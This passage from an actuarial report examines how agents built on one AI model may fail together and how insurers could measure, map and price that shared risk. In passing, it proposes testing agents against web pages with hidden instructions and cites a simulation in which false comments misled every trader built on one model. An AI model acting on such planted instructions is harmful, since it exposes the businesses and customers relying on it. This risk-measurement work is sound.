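An insurer could have 1,000 policyholders using the same model, so their failures could be correlated even if different models never shared an error. But their instructions, tools and guardrails differ, so a fault in the model might cause a claim at one business and not at another. Tieman and Markou tested models without tools or surrounding software, and they describe testing agents as an important next step. No published study appears to have measured how often different deployments of one model fail together.

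An insurer, or several sharing the cost, could find out with an experiment like this:

1. Choose 100 policyholders at random from those that use one model, and make test copies of their agents that issue only pretend refunds.
2. Send every agent the same 1,000 customer requests, five times each.
3. Give every agent the same faults, such as a tool that returns the wrong date or a web page with hidden instructions.
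4. Repeat the requests with the previous version of the model and the next one.
5. Record each costly failure and its cause.
6. Run the same tests on agents built on other providers' models.

The test must use policyholders' actual agents because agents built by one research team would probably be more alike. Comparing the results with those from other providers' models would show whether a request is hard for all of them, in which case changing models wouldn't protect anybody.

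Testers would have to avoid creating shared failures themselves. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors on different questions showed no detectable pattern when each answer was drawn independently. A pattern appeared when the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices) or worked examples in the prompt. Each test should use a new seed, and each agent should keep its own instructions.

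Recording the cause of each failure matters because one fault can look like several. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined about 650 partly correct programs written by language models. Many that failed on different inputs had the same fault. Similarly, an agent that misreads dates might overcharge one retailer's customers and cancel another's orders, and these failures would look unrelated until somebody traced them to the same fault.

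Suppose the 100 agents all receive the same 1,000 requests and each fails on 1% of them, for 1,000 failures in all. If failures were independent, most requests would produce one failure or none, and hardly any would produce more than six. Suppose instead that 60 agents fail on each of ten requests, and the other 400 failures are scattered among the remaining requests. The average failure rate is still 1%, but 60% of the failures now come from requests on which most of the agents fail, and the average correlation between two agents' failures is about 0.35.

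The insurer can't use that figure directly in a portfolio model, because it describes agents that receive identical requests. In real use, one retailer's agent might receive a dangerous request every day while another's might never receive it. The insurer would need policyholders' logs to estimate how often each type of request occurs.

The main test, with three versions of the model, would take 1.5 million runs. At ten cents per run, it would cost $150,000 before grading. That is too much for one policy, but spread across 1,000 policies it would be only $150 each.

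The experiment would measure how far a fault spreads once it exists, but it would provide much less evidence about how often serious faults occur. If the provider made 12 older updates available for testing and none caused widespread failures, the chance that any given update causes them could still be as high as 22%. A dozen updates are too few for an insurer to estimate the frequency of an event with a 1% chance per year.

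The market simulations by Ross and colleagues come closest to such an experiment. The simulated traders all ran on one model. With accurate information, they kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. The team then gave every trader comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, and the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This shows how one false input can mislead many agents at once, but because all the traders had the same setup, it can't show how much varying the deployments would protect against such errors.

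### Mapping the exposure

The next step is to count how many policies depend on each component. Trout and colleagues list quantities that, according to them, nobody tracks systematically:

- the share of agents that rely on the same three model providers
- the share that rely on the same two or three cloud companies or other key services
- the share that use the same tools and data sources
- which agents communicate with one another, and how much traffic passes between them

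Trout and colleagues would also track the size and age of the models in use and how many agents meet a strong safety standard. Once the science improves, they would like to track tendencies such as flattery or willingness to cooperate, which might predict how groups of agents behave.

An insurer could start with a few questions on the application form. This invented map covers 1,000 retailers:

| Retailers | Who built the agent | Model | Cloud | Payment tool |
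|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Retailer | X, current version | 1 | P |
| 200 | Supplier S | X, current version | 2 | Q |
| 100 | Retailer | X, earlier version | 1 | P |
| 400 | Supplier T | Y | 1 | Q |

No supplier serves more than 400 retailers, but 600 depend on Model X and 800 on Cloud 1. A bad update to the current version of X would reach 500 retailers. The insurer should also add up the policy limits in each group, because a small group may have the largest limits. If the 200 retailers that buy from Supplier S have $5 million of cover each and the other 800 have $1 million each, the 200 could claim up to $1 billion in total, compared with $800 million for the rest.

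*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that two vendors' services can run on the same underlying model. The paper is about insurers' own use of AI, but the same applies to policyholders, so a retailer that changes suppliers may still depend on the same model.

Comparing models' errors could expose some of these hidden connections. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An insurer could send a few hundred difficult questions to each applicant's agent and investigate pairs with nearly identical mistakes. Such a match would give the underwriter reason to ask whether the agents share a model, though it wouldn't prove that they do.

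Insurers may be further along than published work suggests. A March 2026 report by Gallagher Re and Testudo, cited in The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*, describes insurers and reinsurers as "actively developing frameworks" to monitor their dependence on the main AI platforms. If some already have such maps, they have little reason to publish them. A reinsurer would need maps in the same format from every insurer it covers, updated often because a supplier can change models within hours.

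### From shared errors to shared claims

The map shows that a fault in the current version of Model X could reach 500 retailers. Fewer will have claims, for four reasons.

Retailers receive different requests, so a fault that appears only when a customer asks about a return from abroad would not affect those that sell only at home. Suppose 450 retailers receive such requests. Safeguards also differ, and at 75 of these retailers an employee checks every refund, which leaves 375. Damages vary too, because a wrong answer about a $10 scarf rarely leads to a claim but one about a $5,000 sofa might. Legal liability depends on the retailer's terms and on the courts in its state. Suppose that customers both lose enough to claim and have a legal case at 300 retailers, compared with the 500 that a test of the model alone would have suggested.

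These shares are guesses, and small changes in them compound. If each of three stages (inputs, safeguards, and damages and liability together) halved the number of retailers, it would fall from 500 to about 60. The experiment across deployments could measure the share for safeguards and would help estimate the share for inputs, but the insurer would still need claims lawyers to estimate damages and liability.

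Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation shows how language models that judge alike can reject the same people. Each employer picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people independently at random. If the models shared a bias, one rejected group could bring discrimination claims against all 20 employers. But some applicants probably got no interviews because they suited none of the jobs, so the 20% doesn't measure liability.

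### Why a small correlation matters

To turn these numbers into a portfolio loss, the insurer needs to know how much the claim count can vary. Suppose it has n policies, each with probability p of a claim in a year, and the average correlation between two policies' claims is r. The variance of the number of claims is:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 2% chance of a claim, expects 20 claims. If claims are independent, the correlation between any two policies (r) is 0 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 4.4 claims. If r is 0.05, the standard deviation is 31.6 claims, about seven times as large, because a correlation that is barely noticeable between two policies adds to the variance for each of the 499,500 pairs.

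With r at 0.05, growing from 1,000 policies to 10,000 lowers the standard deviation only from 158% of expected claims to 157%. Ross and colleagues derive the same lower limit on variance for groups of AI agents. Among their seven models, adding any number of similar models could have removed only about half of a single model's variance.

### Two portfolios with the same expected claims

The standard deviation doesn't show how many claims a bad year could bring. Two portfolios of 1,000 policies might each average 20 claims a year. In one, all claims are independent. The other averages 17 ordinary claims a year, plus a 1% yearly chance that a shared fault causes claims under 300 policies, which adds three claims to the yearly average. Actuaries call this second structure a common-shock model.

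| | Independent claims | Ordinary claims and a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 20 | 20 |
| Average correlation | 0 | 0.045 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 30 |
| 1-in-200-year loss | 32 claims | 317 claims |
| Cost at $50,000 per claim | $1.6 million | $15.9 million |

The fault appears in one year out of 100, so the 1-in-200-year loss is the median loss in fault years, which is 300 claims from the fault plus a typical 17 ordinary ones. This is about ten times that of the independent portfolio, even though the average correlation is below 0.05.

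The insurer couldn't have got this answer from the correlation alone. If every policy's chance of a claim instead rose and fell with gradual changes, such as in how well models perform that year, the loss could be much smaller. With that chance following a beta distribution and the same correlation of 0.045, the 1-in-200-year loss is about 165 claims, roughly half of 317.

Chen shows that data on pairs alone can't solve this problem. If three agents each fail on half of all requests and every pair is statistically independent, all three might never fail together, or they might all fail on a quarter of requests. Comparing them two at a time can't distinguish these cases. In his maths test, a model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that every AI model would fail on 2.3% of questions, less than half of the 5.2% he observed. The gap grew with the number of models, from nothing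 for two to about 2.5-fold for 67 in a simpler version of the calculation. The gap's size is uncertain because it rests on only 17 questions, but an insurer with 1,000 policies should expect the same kind of error.

Better AI models may also reduce an insurer's average losses without reducing its worst losses much. If ordinary claims fall from 17 to 8 and the shared fault stays the same, expected claims fall by almost half, from 20 to 11, but the 1-in-200-year loss falls by only 3%, from 317 to 308. An insurer that cut its capital in proportion to expected claims would have far too little to cover that loss.

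### The inputs nobody has

The common-shock model needs the yearly chance of a fault, the number of policies it hits and the cost per claim. The map and the experiment would help with the number of policies. The chance of a fault is harder to estimate, and it can decide whether the fault shows up in the probable maximum loss at all. This table gives the 1-in-200-year loss with 17 ordinary claims a year:

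| Yearly chance of the fault | Fault hits 60 policies | Fault hits 300 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 31 claims | 31 claims |
| 1% | 77 claims | 317 claims |

At a 0.4% chance per year, the fault is rarer than once in 200 years, so it barely affects the usual measure, however many policies it would hit. But nobody can reliably tell whether an AI fault that has never happened has a 0.4% or a 1% chance of happening each year.

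Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years, is a safer measure. In the worst 0.5% of years, the portfolio with a 0.4% chance of a 300-policy fault averages about 260 claims. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, use expected shortfall in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) to model fleets of AI agents built on one model. They show mathematically that sharing a model keeps expected shortfall above a fixed floor, however many agents join the fleet.

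They also conclude that monitoring can't lower the floor. That depends on their assumption that nobody can intervene in time to stop an irreversible action, such as deleting a database without a backup. But losses from wrong refunds build up over days, so a monitor that catches the fault sooner could reduce them considerably.

Deliberate attacks complicate the estimate further because an attacker gains more by breaking a popular model, whereas a provider's coding mistakes don't become more likely as more retailers use its model. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a larger fleet raises the floor if the attacker's gain grows with the number of users and the cost of the attack doesn't. When more of an insurer's policyholders choose the same provider, the insurer should therefore assume that attacks will be more frequent and hit more policies.

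Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and name calibration, meaning fitting the model to real data, as the central open problem. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which takes an actuarial perspective, also treats calibration as the unsolved problem. It considers the methods for correlated losses mature and says that cyber insurance methods transfer to AI services with "cosmetic changes". More sophisticated mathematics would add little until insurers have better inputs.

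### Catastrophe scenarios

When insurers lack the data to estimate how often a disaster will happen, they often describe a specific one and calculate what it would cost. Trout and colleagues want each AI scenario to define the event, explain how it spreads between businesses, and estimate the probable maximum loss and the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. It should also show how much capital the event would use up, at what point reinsurance would start to pay, and how much cover reinsurers would need to buy for themselves.

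In a simple scenario based on the invented map, an update to Model X makes agents approve refunds they should refuse. As a result, 300 retailers have claims averaging $50,000, or $15 million in total. The insurer pays the first $5 million and its reinsurer pays the other $10 million.

Suppose the reinsurer covers ten insurers with similar portfolios that all depend on Model X. If it treats them as independent, each with a 1% yearly chance of such a loss, it will calculate a 1-in-200-year loss of $10 million, because two or more insurers would rarely have the loss in the same year. But since they share a model, all ten would have the loss in the same year, and the reinsurer would owe $100 million.

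As of 2025, modelling firms had not treated AI as a source of this kind of loss. According to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Guy Carpenter consulted the makers of two leading cyber catastrophe models, CyberCube and Cyence. Both thought AI was not yet used widely enough, or important enough to businesses' revenue, to count as a single point of failure. They expected it mainly to make existing attacks more frequent and damaging. One analyst gave the example of an attacker who could once carry out ten attacks a week and can now carry out 100, which "could start to look like an aggregation."

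That judgment may already be out of date, since Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. It is also too narrow for liability insurers. CyberCube defines a single point of failure as a cyber incident on a shared technology that may disrupt many companies' operations. An AI model that keeps running but gives wrong answers does not disrupt anyone's operations at first, so a risk model built on this definition could miss the resulting claims entirely.

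Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published cyber catastrophe scenarios with loss estimates. Trout and colleagues want similar scenarios for AI but list none in their survey of current work. They call on modelling firms, academic centres, the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority to start developing them, echoing a call from the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee. They also suggest using the US federal terrorism insurance programme, under which the Federal Insurance Office asks participating insurers each year to model a particular terrorist attack. The office could choose an attack that involves AI.

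The failure of a large cloud company is relatively easy to model in a cyber scenario. It has a clear start and end, the cost of each hour offline is fairly easy to estimate, and modellers could map many of the dependencies between companies and their suppliers. AI outages fit this approach well, so cyber models could probably include them by adding AI model providers to their list of shared services. A scenario in which an AI model behaves wrongly also needs assumptions about how long the fault goes unnoticed, how many customers it harms and how courts assign blame.

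Insurers can use small incidents to test some of these assumptions before a large one occurs. After a provider has an outage or withdraws an update, an insurer could ask its policyholders whether the event affected them, when they noticed, what it cost them and whether their backup worked. If the map predicts that an outage will affect 600 retailers and only 200 report trouble, the insurer can use their answers to find out whether the map is out of date or most of the backups worked.
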